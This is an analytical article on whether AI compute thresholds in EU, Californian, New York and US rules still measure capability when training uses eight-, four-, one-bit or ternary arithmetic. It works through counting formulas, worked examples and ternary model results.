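# Whether FLOP and accelerator-count thresholds still measure AI capability under new hardware

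## What do compute thresholds count, and why do governments use them?

A compute threshold is an amount of computing above which a legal rule applies. It may be measured as the number of arithmetic operations used to make an AI model, the speed of a computer, or a number of chips. The European Union, California and New York use compute thresholds to decide which AI developers must do extra safety work, and the United States uses a related measure to decide which chips companies may export. These rules are based on the assumption that more arithmetic generally means a more capable system. But some chips now work with eight-bit, four-bit or even one-bit numbers, and others imitate the brain's signalling and do little conventional arithmetic. These changes raise the question of whether a count of operations or chips still identifies powerful AI.

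### Operations, speed and precision

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are large collections of numbers called weights, arranged in a fixed pattern of calculations. An artificial neuron with three inputs multiplies each input by a weight and adds the products, which takes three multiplications and two additions. Each of these is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, if the chip stores the numbers in floating-point form, the computer's version of scientific notation. The neuron therefore performs five FLOP each time it runs. A large model repeats such calculations across billions of weights and a very large amount of text, and the total can pass 10^25, a one followed by 25 zeros.

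Precision is the number of bits in each stored number. Sixteen bits can represent at most 65,536 values, eight bits 256, four bits 16, and one bit two. Shorter numbers need less memory and simpler circuits, so a chip can usually process more of them per second. An operation on four-bit numbers is less work than one on sixteen-bit numbers, and whoever drafts a threshold has to decide whether to count the two equally.

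FLOP measures an amount of computation, and FLOP/s (operations per second) measures its speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens the amount to the distance a car has travelled. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, reaching 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 chip-weeks, or some 5,300 chips running for ten weeks. Real chips don't sustain their top speed, so a real run would need more chips or more time.

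The A100 is an accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Accelerators sit on a spectrum from general-purpose processors, through graphics processors (GPUs) such as the A100, to circuits designed for a single algorithm.

Developers use chips to train a model, which adjusts its weights as it works through data, and then to run the finished model for users, which is called inference. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in training, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that a popular service answers so many requests that its total inference compute can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude. Most AI thresholds count only training compute.

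Definitions of "training" differ in which computation they count. Developers first pre-train a model in one very large run on general data, then improve it with fine-tuning on narrower data and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They wrote in 2024 that fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of, and that re-measuring every version would be a heavy burden because many downstream companies fine-tune the same model. By contrast, under a recital of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, the total includes the computation used for all activities meant to improve a model before its release, including generating artificial training data.

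### The thresholds and their present status

The table lists the main thresholds. Its entries for the two state laws are based on *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026), and those for the American cluster and chip rules on *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026).

| Rule | What it measures | Line | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: presumption of "systemic risk" | Total training compute | 10^25 FLOP | In force; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
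| EU guidelines: indicator of a general-purpose model | Training compute, for models that generate language, images or video | 10^23 FLOP | In use since 2025; not legally binding |
| California, SB 53 | Training operations, integer or floating-point | 10^26 | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Training compute | 10^26 | Signed as amended, 27 March 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110: models | Training operations | 10^26 | Revoked, January 2025 |
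| US Executive Order 14110: clusters | Speed, plus networking above 100 Gbit/s | 10^20 operations per second | Revoked, January 2025 |
| US chip export controls | Performance of each chip | Set by chip category | Operating as of April 2026 |
| Treaty proposals | Operations performed, chips held | Varies | Proposals only |

Thresholds entered law through the American order, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked on taking office. The order used two numbers, 10^26 operations for an amount of computation and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster's speed. A cluster running at exactly that speed would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, a little under twelve days. California's governor vetoed a bill with a compute threshold in 2024, but a later law, SB 53, took effect there. SB 53 and New York's act both apply the label "large frontier developer",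 or its equivalent, only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so compute alone does not decide which companies have the full set of duties.

In the EU, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to be among the most advanced. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer whose model crosses that threshold, or will cross it, must notify the Commission within two weeks and may contest the presumption in the same notice. The Commission can also treat a model below that threshold as one of the most advanced. The lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion weights on a large dataset, is a looser test. A model above it may be too narrow to count as general-purpose, and a model below it may qualify. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification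 uses more than a third of the original's training compute.

The EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP has stayed the same despite repeated calls to change it. In July 2025 MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that France and Germany wanted it raised to spare local firms, and that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who favoured a revision. An internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April the Commission still had not committed to a change, and Bertuzzi (2026) wrote that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months. EU lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 without changing the threshold, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.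 Uuk (2026) lists no change to it among the official developments in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, dated 24 November.

The same article of the Act obliges the Commission to revise the threshold when technology requires it, and gives "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as examples. Cheaper, faster hardware lets smaller developers reach the threshold, which Heim and Koessler treat as a reason to raise it, but a given number of operations still yields roughly the same capability. Better algorithms also let smaller developers reach the threshold, but they are a reason to lower it too, because a model can reach the same capability with fewer operations. Low-precision hardware doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it can change what one operation is.

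Thresholds on chips, by contrast, apply before anyone trains a model. American export controls restrict chips above set levels of performance, measured as a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Treaty proposals go further. Ansari describes one for a "Global Compute Pause Button", which would include caps on operations, offline licences, and chip registries.

### Why count arithmetic at all?

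Heim and Koessler argue that compute is useful to regulators largely because it can be estimated before training, when a model cannot yet be tested for dangerous abilities. Some precautions, such as guarding a model's weights against theft, have to start during training. A developer can estimate the number of operations from the model's design and the amount of data, and has good commercial reasons to get the estimate right, since a leading model may need tens of thousands of GPUs. After training, the developer can repeat the calculation or work out the total from how many chips ran and for how long.

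The second route helps with verification because a cloud company that rents out chips knows how many a customer used and for how many hours, and it can report that without seeing the customer's data or model design. Checking a capability test may require access to both. Ansari adds that training runs are detectable because they need buildings, chips and a great deal of electricity, and that governments can restrict access to chips far more easily than access to ideas.

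Compute is also linked to capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, in which training a model with more compute, data and weights lowers its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts data. Performance on practical tasks tends to improve as loss falls, though less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites early versions of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, which scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when their scores jumped. Such jumps make compute a poor guide to any particular skill, but they are also a reason to examine each larger model closely, because it may have new skills that its makers did not foresee.

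Heim and Koessler also think training compute is hard to game. A developer could escape a benchmark-based rule by making a model do badly on the test while keeping its abilities intact, but cutting training compute produces a weaker model if the design and training algorithm stay the same. This part of their case is the most vulnerable to new hardware, because it also assumes that the number format stays the same. If a developer could reach the same capability with operations that a rule counts at a discount or not at all, it could stay under the threshold without weakening the model.

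Finally, training runs that use more compute cost more. At a rental price of $1.80 an hour for Nvidia's H100 accelerator, Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a 10^25 FLOP run costs about $7 million, and for a 10^26 FLOP run about $70 million. Thresholds at those levels leave out university groups and most start-ups. This advantage fades with time, because the computation a dollar buys on GPUs for machine learning had been doubling about every two years.

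Heim and Koessler acknowledge that compute is an imprecise measure of risk. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. Hooker argued in 2024 that compute was a poor proxy for risk and that thresholds might soon become obsolete. Heim and Koessler respond by proposing to use the threshold only as a first filter. Crossing it should trigger notification, testing and closer attention, and the test results should then determine what safeguards the model needs. They compare this to an EU rule that requires online platforms with 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess their systemic risks.

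Compute thresholds serve only as a filter for deciding which models to test, so undercounting is a worse error than overcounting. If new hardware inflates a model's count, the developer fills in some forms and the model is cleared after testing, but if it lowers the count, the model may never be tested unless an authority notices it by other means.

Heim and Koessler acknowledge that no standard method exists for measuring training compute. They consider the exact details unimportant because the compute used in the largest runs had been growing about fourfold a year, which would soon outweigh a modest error. This seems right for errors of 10% or 20%, but a counting rule that could change a total by a factor of four would shift a model by a full year of that growth. A factor of ten separates the European threshold from the Californian one.

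### Three tests for a threshold

A threshold has to pass three tests on any new kind of hardware before it can do the job its defenders give it.

A compute threshold needs a well-defined count, so that two competent engineers looking at the same training run arrive at roughly the same number. The wording of existing rules already leaves room for disagreement. California's law covers "integer or floating-point" operations, while the AI Act mentions only floating-point ones and leaves the Commission to explain how to convert other formats.

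Someone other than the developer also has to be able to observe the count, which is mostly not possible yet. Ansari notes that the EU and US rules rely on figures developers report themselves, and that neither government has set up an independent technical means of checking them. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, raises the same problem with the AI Act's most demanding duties and calls for the EU to build the capacity to verify compute claims.

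The count also has to track capability, so that models above the threshold can generally do more than models below it. Factors other than hardware affect this relationship. Better algorithms, further training after the main run and heavy computation at inference all weaken the link between training compute and capability, even on ordinary GPUs. A small model that does surprisingly well on an unusual chip is therefore weak evidence about the chip. A test of the hardware's effect should keep the model's design, data and training method as nearly constant as possible and change only the chip or the number format.

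## How are operations counted when the numbers have eight, four or one bit?

The AI Act sets its threshold in floating-point operations but gives no method for counting them. The European Commission provided one in July 2025, in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A developer may estimate its total by any method, as long as it believes the figure is accurate to within 30% and records its assumptions. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

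### What goes into the total

The Commission gives "training compute" two meanings, depending on the threshold. For the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, a developer counts only the computation that directly changes the model's weights. For the 10^25 threshold, the developer generally also counts any other computation that contributes to the model's capabilities.

If a developer has a model write 100 texts and trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts towards the 10^25 threshold, because the developer could not have picked the ten without generating the rest. The computation does not count if the texts are publicly available, since developers may be unable to tell such texts from other public data. A developer that builds a model by merging the weights of existing ones adds in the computation used to train each of them.

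The count excludes several large items. Developers need not count safety tests and other evaluations, or research experiments that only taught their staff something. They also don't count the training of a "parent" model whose outputs another model learns to imitate, or of reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. They leave out calculations that chips repeat to avoid storing the results, although a log of the chips' activity would include that work.

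Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose a different rule in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study by outside researchers for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. They would exclude the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data, because the data could train any model and auditors can seldom tell which model produced it. They would count the compute used to generate data that is useful only to the model being trained. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate and about 10^11 FLOP to learn from, so counting only the learning step would miss more than 99% of the work, a larger difference than any change of number format would make.

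### Two ways to estimate it

The Commission describes two methods. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is training compute, N the number of chips, L the time they ran, in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U the average share of that speed the chips reached. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results. According to Erben and colleagues, U is usually between 20% and 60% for language models, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or for the results of other calculations.

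The other method starts from the model's design. For large language models of the usual type, the Commission accepts an approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training takes approximately 6PD FLOP, where P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, the short fragments of text that the model processes in training. When the model makes a prediction, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. Working backwards from the error to find out how to adjust the weights takes about four more, for a total of six. One language model in the annex has 1.7 billion weights and processed 36 trillion tokens, which gives 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The approximation assumes that every weight is active for every token. For models that use only part of their weights at a time, Erben and colleagues count only the active ones.

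The formula 6 × P × D does not depend on the chip or the length of the numbers, so a developer that trains the same model on the same data gets the same operation count in 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic. The hardware formula should also give that count, but only if the developer chooses H carefully.

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models whose developers had published enough detail, and the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. That is more than the Commission's 30% margin, although developers have better records of their own runs than outsiders do. Even a 30% error matters near the threshold, because a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

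### One training run in sixteen and eight bits

The annex includes a worked example for "Model H", a language model with a billion weights that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100. The H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second (TFLOP/s) in 16-bit arithmetic, and the Commission assumes that the chips reached 50% of this. Multiplying 370,000 hours by 3,600 seconds per hour, 989 × 10^12 operations per second and 0.5 gives about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which the annex lists as 6.5 × 10^23.

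If the developer had used 8-bit floating-point numbers, which an H100 handles about twice as fast, the same run would have taken half as many chip-hours, 185,000. Hours multiplied by speed would still give the same total. The total would be wrong if someone took the hours from one format and the speed from the other.

| Run | Chip-hours | Peak speed in the formula | Estimated training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
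| 16-bit, with the 16-bit speed | 370,000 | 989 TFLOP/s | 6.6 × 10^23 |
| 8-bit, with the 8-bit speed | 185,000 | 1,978 TFLOP/s | 6.6 × 10^23 |
| 8-bit, with the 16-bit speed | 185,000 | 989 TFLOP/s | 3.3 × 10^23 |
| 16-bit, with the 8-bit speed | 370,000 | 1,978 TFLOP/s | 1.3 × 10^24 |

For a model this small the mistake has no legal effect, since all four results are above 10^23 and far below 10^25. But a developer that used 1.5 × 10^25 operations in 8-bit arithmetic and looked up the 16-bit speed would report 7.5 × 10^24 and conclude that it did not have to notify.

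Switching to eight bits seldom makes a real run exactly twice as fast. If it made Model H's training only 1.6 times as fast, the run would take about 231,000 chip-hours and the chips would reach 40% of their 8-bit peak instead of 50%. The estimated total would still be 6.6 × 10^23 if the developer used the 40% figure, but it would be a quarter too high if the developer kept using 50%.

A developer can avoid this problem by measuring utilisation, U, as the speed the chips reached divided by their peak speed, H. The formula multiplies U by H, so H cancels out, leaving the number of operations the chips performed each second. To calculate that number, the developer has to know how many operations the model needs per token. The other formula starts from the same figure, so the two methods agree almost by construction. Outsiders have to assume a value for U, as the Commission did. If a cloud company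 knows a customer's chip-hours but not the number format, its estimate is uncertain by a factor of two even before it assumes a value for U.

An assumed value can be far off, as Model H shows. By the 6 × P × D formula, a model with a billion weights would have to process about 110 trillion tokens to use 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP, three times as many as any other language model in the annex. Either its chips ran well below 50% of their peak or part of the 370,000 hours was spent on something other than ordinary training.

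Most training also mixes formats. Erben and colleagues advise developers to use the format of the matrix multiplications, which make up nearly all the work, and to ignore the small remainder done in 32 bits. If the format changes between phases of training, each phase is counted at the peak speed for its own format. When a chip runs two jobs at once in different formats, its logs do not separate them, so the study applies the speed of the shortest format to everything, which may overstate the total. If a chip spent half its time on 16-bit work and half on 8-bit work, the excess would be a quarter of the reported figure, just inside the Commission's margin.

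### Equal counting and bit-weighted counting

These calculations follow a one-sentence rule in the annex that developers should count all operations equally, whatever their floating-point precision. Erben and colleagues recommend the same because, they say, a model trained in 32-bit arithmetic performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of operations in 16-bit arithmetic. They give no figures for this. They extend the rule to eight bits but don't make the comparison for four bits or one, so the rule is an extrapolation for very short numbers.

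An alternative is to weight each operation by the length of its numbers, so that an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. American export controls rate chips this way. Here are the totals the two conventions would give for Model H on an imaginary chip whose speed doubles every time the length of the numbers halves. The bit-weighted totals are in 16-bit equivalents.

| Bits per number | Chip-hours | Equal count | Bit-weighted count |
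|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 370,000 | 6.6 × 10^23 | 6.6 × 10^23 |
| 8 | 185,000 | 6.6 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^23 |
| 4 | 92,500 | 6.6 × 10^23 | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| 1 | 23,000 | 6.6 × 10^23 | 0.4 × 10^23 |

On a chip where speed multiplied by bit length is constant, the bit-weighted total falls in proportion to chip-hours, so it measures how much chip time the run took, whatever the number format. If every operation counts equally, the total depends instead on the size of the model and the amount of data.

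For a threshold on models, it is better to count all operations equally, whatever their precision. Under a bit-weighted rule, a developer could halve its total by switching from 16 to 8 bits, and if Erben and colleagues are right about precision, the model would be about as capable as before. Equal counting would leave the total unchanged. If one-bit models turn out to be much weaker than their operation counts suggest, equal counting will overstate them, which would mean some unnecessary paperwork. It also lets developers reach the threshold with less computing time when they use lower precision. At 50% utilisation, 10^25 operations take about 5.6 million H100-hours in 16-bit arithmetic and 2.8 million in 8-bit. Bit-weighting is more useful for controls on chips, where officials want to know how much work the hardware can do before they know what anyone will use it for.

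Erben and colleagues make one exception to equal counting, for BitNet, a type of language model whose one-bit weights need much simpler circuits. They put the energy for one multiplication and one addition at 7.66 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) in a 16-bit model and 0.20 picojoules in BitNet. They divide the six in the formula by the ratio of these energies, about 38, and suggest that BitNet's training compute could be as low as 0.16 × P × D.

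This discount is hard to defend as a count of operations, because the energy figures still include a multiplication and an addition for each weight. The operations use less energy, but there are just as many of them. The study describes the 0.16 in a footnote as a formula for inference, while binary-weight networks normally keep higher-precision numbers during training. The discount is also far larger than any other in the guidance. A one-bit model would have to reach about 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP by the ordinary formula, well beyond even California's threshold, before its discounted total passed 10^25. The Commission did not include the discount in its annex.

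### Is a sign flip an operation?

The Commission's rule deals with floating-point numbers of different lengths. But many chips do their 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic on integers, and a single bit has no room for the exponent that makes a number floating-point. How these operations are counted therefore depends more on the legal definition than on the formula.

*Article 3* of the AI Act, on the European Commission's site, defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". The wording is the same in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, which includes the amendments of July 2026. An assignment stores a value, so the definition, read literally, might count each multiplication twice, once for the arithmetic and once for saving the result. In practice, the usual convention counts each addition, subtraction or multiplication as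 one operation, as in UT Austin's *Subsection C.1.1 Computation with scalars*, and the Commission's own formulas follow it.

California's law, by contrast, counts "integer or floating-point operations". The copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total, but the law does not define an operation or set a rule on precision. New York adopted the same phrase in an act that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The table applies both wordings to the kinds of arithmetic that low-precision chips perform.

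| Arithmetic | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two 8-bit floating-point numbers | Counts | Counts |
| Multiplying two 8-bit integers | Outside the definition | Counts |
| Adding floating-point numbers without multiplying | Counts | Counts |
| Adding integers without multiplying | Outside the definition | Counts |
| Flipping the sign of a floating-point number | Counts on a literal reading | Unclear |
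| One-bit logic | Outside the definition | Unclear |

In a network whose weights are all +1 or −1, sign flips replace multiplication, because multiplying a number by such a weight either leaves it unchanged or reverses its sign. If sign flips don't count as operations, a three-input neuron needs two operations instead of five, and the total for a neuron with thousands of inputs falls by almost exactly half. The textbook convention doesn't cover sign flips. The small open-source tool described in counted-float's *FLOP types* counts them as a separate type of operation, alongside taking an absolute value, which ordinary PC processors do with a bitwise logic instruction. Two careful engineers could therefore report totals that differ by about a factor of two for the same run.

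The gap widens if the inputs are single bits as well. A neuron might have 64 inputs, each +1 or −1, and 64 weights of the same kind. A processor can compare all 64 pairs of bits in one instruction and count the matches in another. Conventional arithmetic would need 64 multiplications and 63 additions for the same result. Under the European definition the total is zero, because the calculation involves no floating-point numbers. Under the American wording it could be two, if each instruction is an operation, or 127, if each bit is an integer and the engineer counts the equivalent multiplications and additions. Ordinary arithmetic is ambiguous in a milder way, since chips usually multiply and add in a single instruction that manufacturers rate as two operations.

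A developer that trained a language model largely in integer arithmetic could use the European definition to argue that most of its computation does not count. The Commission could reasonably reply that its general rule covers all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, and that 6 × P × D gives the full total for any number format. The Act describes a floating-point number as an integer scaled by a power of a fixed base, so integer formats that scale each block of weights by a power of two may also fit that description. But the definition is explicit and the annex has no rule for integers, so a company facing a fine would have a serious argument in court.

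New York's original act covered models trained with more than 10^26 "computational operations" at a cost of over $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). That phrase would easily have covered one-bit logic, but legislators dropped it to match California. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definition of a frontier model, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The criteria, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, include whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them and whether outsiders can verify it. The formula 6 × P × D suits the first criterion, and the hardware formula suits the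 second as long as the outsider also knows the number format.

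## Does a network with one-bit weights take less compute to train?

A network with one-bit weights takes about as much computation to train as an ordinary network of the same size. During training, developers usually keep a high-precision copy of every weight, and much of the computation doesn't involve the one-bit weights. The finished model runs with far less memory and simpler arithmetic than an ordinary one.

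### How signs replace multiplication

The calculation inside a neuron is called a dot product. With inputs of 0.5, −1.2, 2.0 and 0.3 and weights of 0.8, −0.4, 0.1 and −0.9, the four products are 0.40, 0.48, 0.20 and −0.27, which add up to 0.81. That takes four multiplications and three additions, or seven FLOP.

A binary network keeps only the sign of each weight, so the weights become +1, −1, +1 and −1. The chip leaves the first and third inputs alone, flips the signs of the other two, and adds them all to get 0.5 + 1.2 + 2.0 − 0.3 = 3.4. It then multiplies the sum by the average size of the original weights, 0.55, to restore the scale. In a neuron with thousands of inputs, that single multiplication adds negligible compute.

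A ternary network also allows weights of zero. One common method divides each weight by the average size of the weights and rounds the result to the nearest of −1, 0 and +1. Here the small weight of 0.1 becomes zero, so the chip can ignore its input.

| Weights | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision: 0.8, −0.4, 0.1, −0.9 | 0.40 + 0.48 + 0.20 − 0.27 | 0.81 |
| Binary: +1, −1, +1, −1 | (0.5 + 1.2 + 2.0 − 0.3) × 0.55 | 1.87 |
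| Ternary: +1, −1, 0, −1 | (0.5 + 1.2 − 0.3) × 0.55 | 0.77 |

The binary answer is far off because the tiny weight now matters as much as the largest one. Errors partly cancel over thousands of inputs, and training adjusts the weights to allow for the rounding, but the example shows why most recent "one-bit" language models are really ternary. They are also called "1.58-bit" models because three possible values carry about 1.58 bits of information. Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey (2026), in *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs*, examined 29 ternary models and found that zeros made up as much as 51.5% of the weights. At that share, a chip that could skip zeros would do about half the additions.

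### Why training keeps full-precision weights

For each weight, training software calculates a gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if the weight changed slightly, and then moves the weight a very small step in the direction that lowers the loss. A one-bit weight can only keep its value or switch between +1 and −1, so it can't take such small steps.

The usual solution is to store a high-precision number, called the latent weight, for each binary weight. The binary weight is the sign of the latent weight. If the latent weight starts at 0.05 and each training step lowers it by 0.02, it goes to 0.03, then 0.01, then −0.01, so the binary weight stays at +1 for two steps and flips to −1 on the third. Without the latent weight, the first two updates would be lost.

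Rounding also makes the true gradient zero almost everywhere, because a small change in a latent weight almost never changes its sign. The network would learn nothing from this gradient, so developers use the straight-through estimator. The software makes a prediction with the rounded weights, calculates the gradient for them, and applies it to the latent weights as if no rounding had taken place. According to *Highly Efficient and Effective LLMs with Multi-Boolean Architectures* (2025), the noise from this approximation can make training oscillate or become unstable.

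With this procedure, one-bit weights save no memory during training. In *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights*, Bonin (2026) counts 97 bits per weight for the standard method: a 32-bit latent weight, two 32-bit running averages that the training algorithm keeps, and the one-bit sign. Ordinary 32-bit training needs 96. A binary model with 100 million weights takes up 12.5 megabytes when finished and about 1.2 gigabytes during training.

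### Which parts of the arithmetic get cheaper

The six operations in the formula 6 × P × D come from three matrix multiplications in each layer, each of which takes one multiplication and one addition per weight. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026), a study of 4-bit training, describes these three matrix multiplications.

| Calculation | What the chip multiplies | Do binary weights remove the multiplication? |
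|---|---|---|
| Making the prediction | Inputs by weights | Yes |
| Passing the error back to earlier layers | Errors by weights | Yes |
| Finding the gradient for each weight | Errors by inputs | No |

Even on an ideal chip where sign flips took no compute, binary weights would only cut the six operations to four. If the two calculations that use the weights took no energy, the gradient calculation would still use a third of the original amount, so binary weights could cut the arithmetic's energy use by at most a factor of three unless the developer also used fewer bits for the errors and inputs. The roughly 38-fold discount that Erben and colleagues suggested for BitNet is therefore far too large for training.

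Measured savings on existing chips are smaller still, or negative. *BitCPM CANN 3B* describes a family of ternary models that OpenBMB, the developer of the open MiniCPM models, trained in 2026 on Huawei's Ascend accelerators. Each chip sustained 155 TFLOP/s in full-precision training and 148 in ternary training, so the ternary run takes nearly 5% more chip time for the same number of operations. The extra time arises because the chips do the rounding on top of the ordinary arithmetic. *MiniCPM4* (2025) describes an earlier attempt by OpenBMB to limit this overhead by starting from a model already trained in high precision and using ternary weights only for the later part of training.

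### BitNet b1.58 2B4T

Microsoft's BitNet b1.58 2B4T, released in 2025, was the first openly available ternary language model of its size to be trained from scratch. It has about 2 billion ternary weights, uses 8-bit integer inputs to each layer and was trained on 4 trillion tokens (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report*). Microsoft also published the 16-bit "master" weights, which are needed for any further training.

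BitNet's training compute is 6 × (2 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^12), or 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP. The rounded figure of 2 billion weights is slightly low. The layer sizes in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* imply about 2.1 billion weights in the layers, assuming the usual three matrices in each feed-forward block, plus 0.33 billion in the table that represents the vocabulary. Counting all of these weights raises the total to 5.8 × 10^22 FLOP. Both totals are below the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 and roughly 200 times below 10^25.

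Ma and colleagues compared BitNet with full-precision models of similar size. The compute figures in the table are 6 × P × D, with P taken as each model's nominal size, and the energy figures are for a sequence of 512 tokens. The table leaves out two models that learned partly from larger ones, because the formula doesn't capture the computation behind them.

| Model | Training tokens | Training compute | Memory | Estimated energy | Average score |
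|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitNet b1.58 2B | 4 trillion | 4.8 × 10^22 | 0.4 GB | 0.028 J | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 18 trillion | 1.6 × 10^23 | 2.6 GB | 0.347 J | 55.2 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 11 trillion | 1.1 × 10^23 | 3.2 GB | 0.425 J | 48.7 |
| MiniCPM 2B | 1.1 trillion | 1.3 × 10^22 | 4.8 GB | 0.649 J | 42.1 |

BitNet nearly matched Qwen2.5 with about a third of the operations, but this doesn't establish that ternary weights learn more from each operation, because the models also differ in their data, size and fine-tuning. BitNet's training data included synthetic maths problems, and it beat Qwen2.5 on grade-school maths (58.4 against 56.8) but trailed it on broad knowledge (53.2 against 60.3). MiniCPM scored only 4.4 on the grade-school maths test, which lowered its average. That score is so low that the test set-up may be at fault.

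An earlier paper on the same design, *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (2024), compares more closely matched models. Its ternary model with 3 billion weights reached a perplexity of 9.91, against 10.04 for a full-precision model of the same size. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next token, so lower is better. The ternary model's average benchmark accuracy was 50.2%, against 49.7% for the full-precision model. At this size, ternary weights caused no measurable loss of quality, and the training FLOP count was the same.

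The energy figures in the table are estimates that cover arithmetic but not moving numbers between memory and processor. Ma and colleagues assumed 0.007 picojoules for adding two 8-bit integers and 0.50 for multiplying and adding 16-bit numbers. They measured speed on a laptop processor, where BitNet took 29 milliseconds per token and Qwen2.5 took 65, but the two models ran on different software. On its *bitnet b1.58 2B 4T* page, Microsoft warns users not to expect any gain in speed or energy efficiency from the standard software library, which has no routines for ternary weights. For GPUs, Ma and colleagues had to write their own program, which packs four ternary weights into a byte and unpacks them just before use.

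### The ternary models of 2026

The 2026 models provide better evidence on quality because their developers compared each with a full-precision version of the same design. The table shows average benchmark scores. OpenBMB and PrismML, a company that compresses language models, used different sets of tests, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Model | Full precision | Ternary | One-bit |
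|---|---|---|---|
| BitCPM-CANN 0.5B | 57.7 | 52.0 | – |
| BitCPM-CANN 1B | 65.3 | 63.4 | – |
| BitCPM-CANN 3B | 74.4 | 72.3 | – |
| BitCPM-CANN 8B | 81.3 | 77.8 | – |
| Bonsai 27B (July) | 85.1 | 80.5 | 76.1 |
| Bonsai 2 27B (September) | 85.4 | 83.9 | – |

OpenBMB's smallest model lost a tenth of its score, and the larger three lost 3% to 4%. The loss does not shrink steadily with size, since the 8B model lost more than the 3B one. In July, PrismML had one full-precision model at two levels of compression. PrismML's *Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf* reports that going from three possible values per weight to two lowered the score by another four points.

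The losses vary by task, which an average doesn't show. The July ternary model scored 99.2 on competition maths problems, against 99.4 for its full-precision parent, but it lost nine points on a test of customer-service tasks with tools and eleven on a test of expert questions with images. These harder tasks are closer to the abilities that regulators worry about. Bonsai 2 recovered much of the difference. PrismML's *Introducing Bonsai 2 27B* reports that the ternary model trails by about two points on tool use and three on vision.

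PrismML derived Bonsai 2 from Qwen3.8 27B, which already had the model's abilities, so the training compute behind it includes everything used to train Qwen plus the compute used for the conversion. The conversion shrinks the model from 54 gigabytes to 5.9, and it runs on a single consumer graphics card. PrismML reports that it uses 0.714 milliwatt-hours per token on an RTX 4090, or about 2.6 joules, which the company says is 40% better than a full-precision model with 8 billion weights. Per weight, that energy use is more than a thousand times the arithmetic-only estimate for BitNet. Much of the difference probably comes from moving data and from running a large card for one user.

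### Training in eight and four bits

The low-precision formats that do reduce the compute needed for training use fewer bits for all the numbers, including the errors and inputs. Eight-bit floating-point training is now practical for large language models, and Agrusa and colleagues cite work by the Chinese developer DeepSeek as one example. Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips also have circuits for a 4-bit format, NVFP4, in which each small block of numbers shares a scaling factor. This lets the 16 available values cover very large numbers in one block and very small ones in another.

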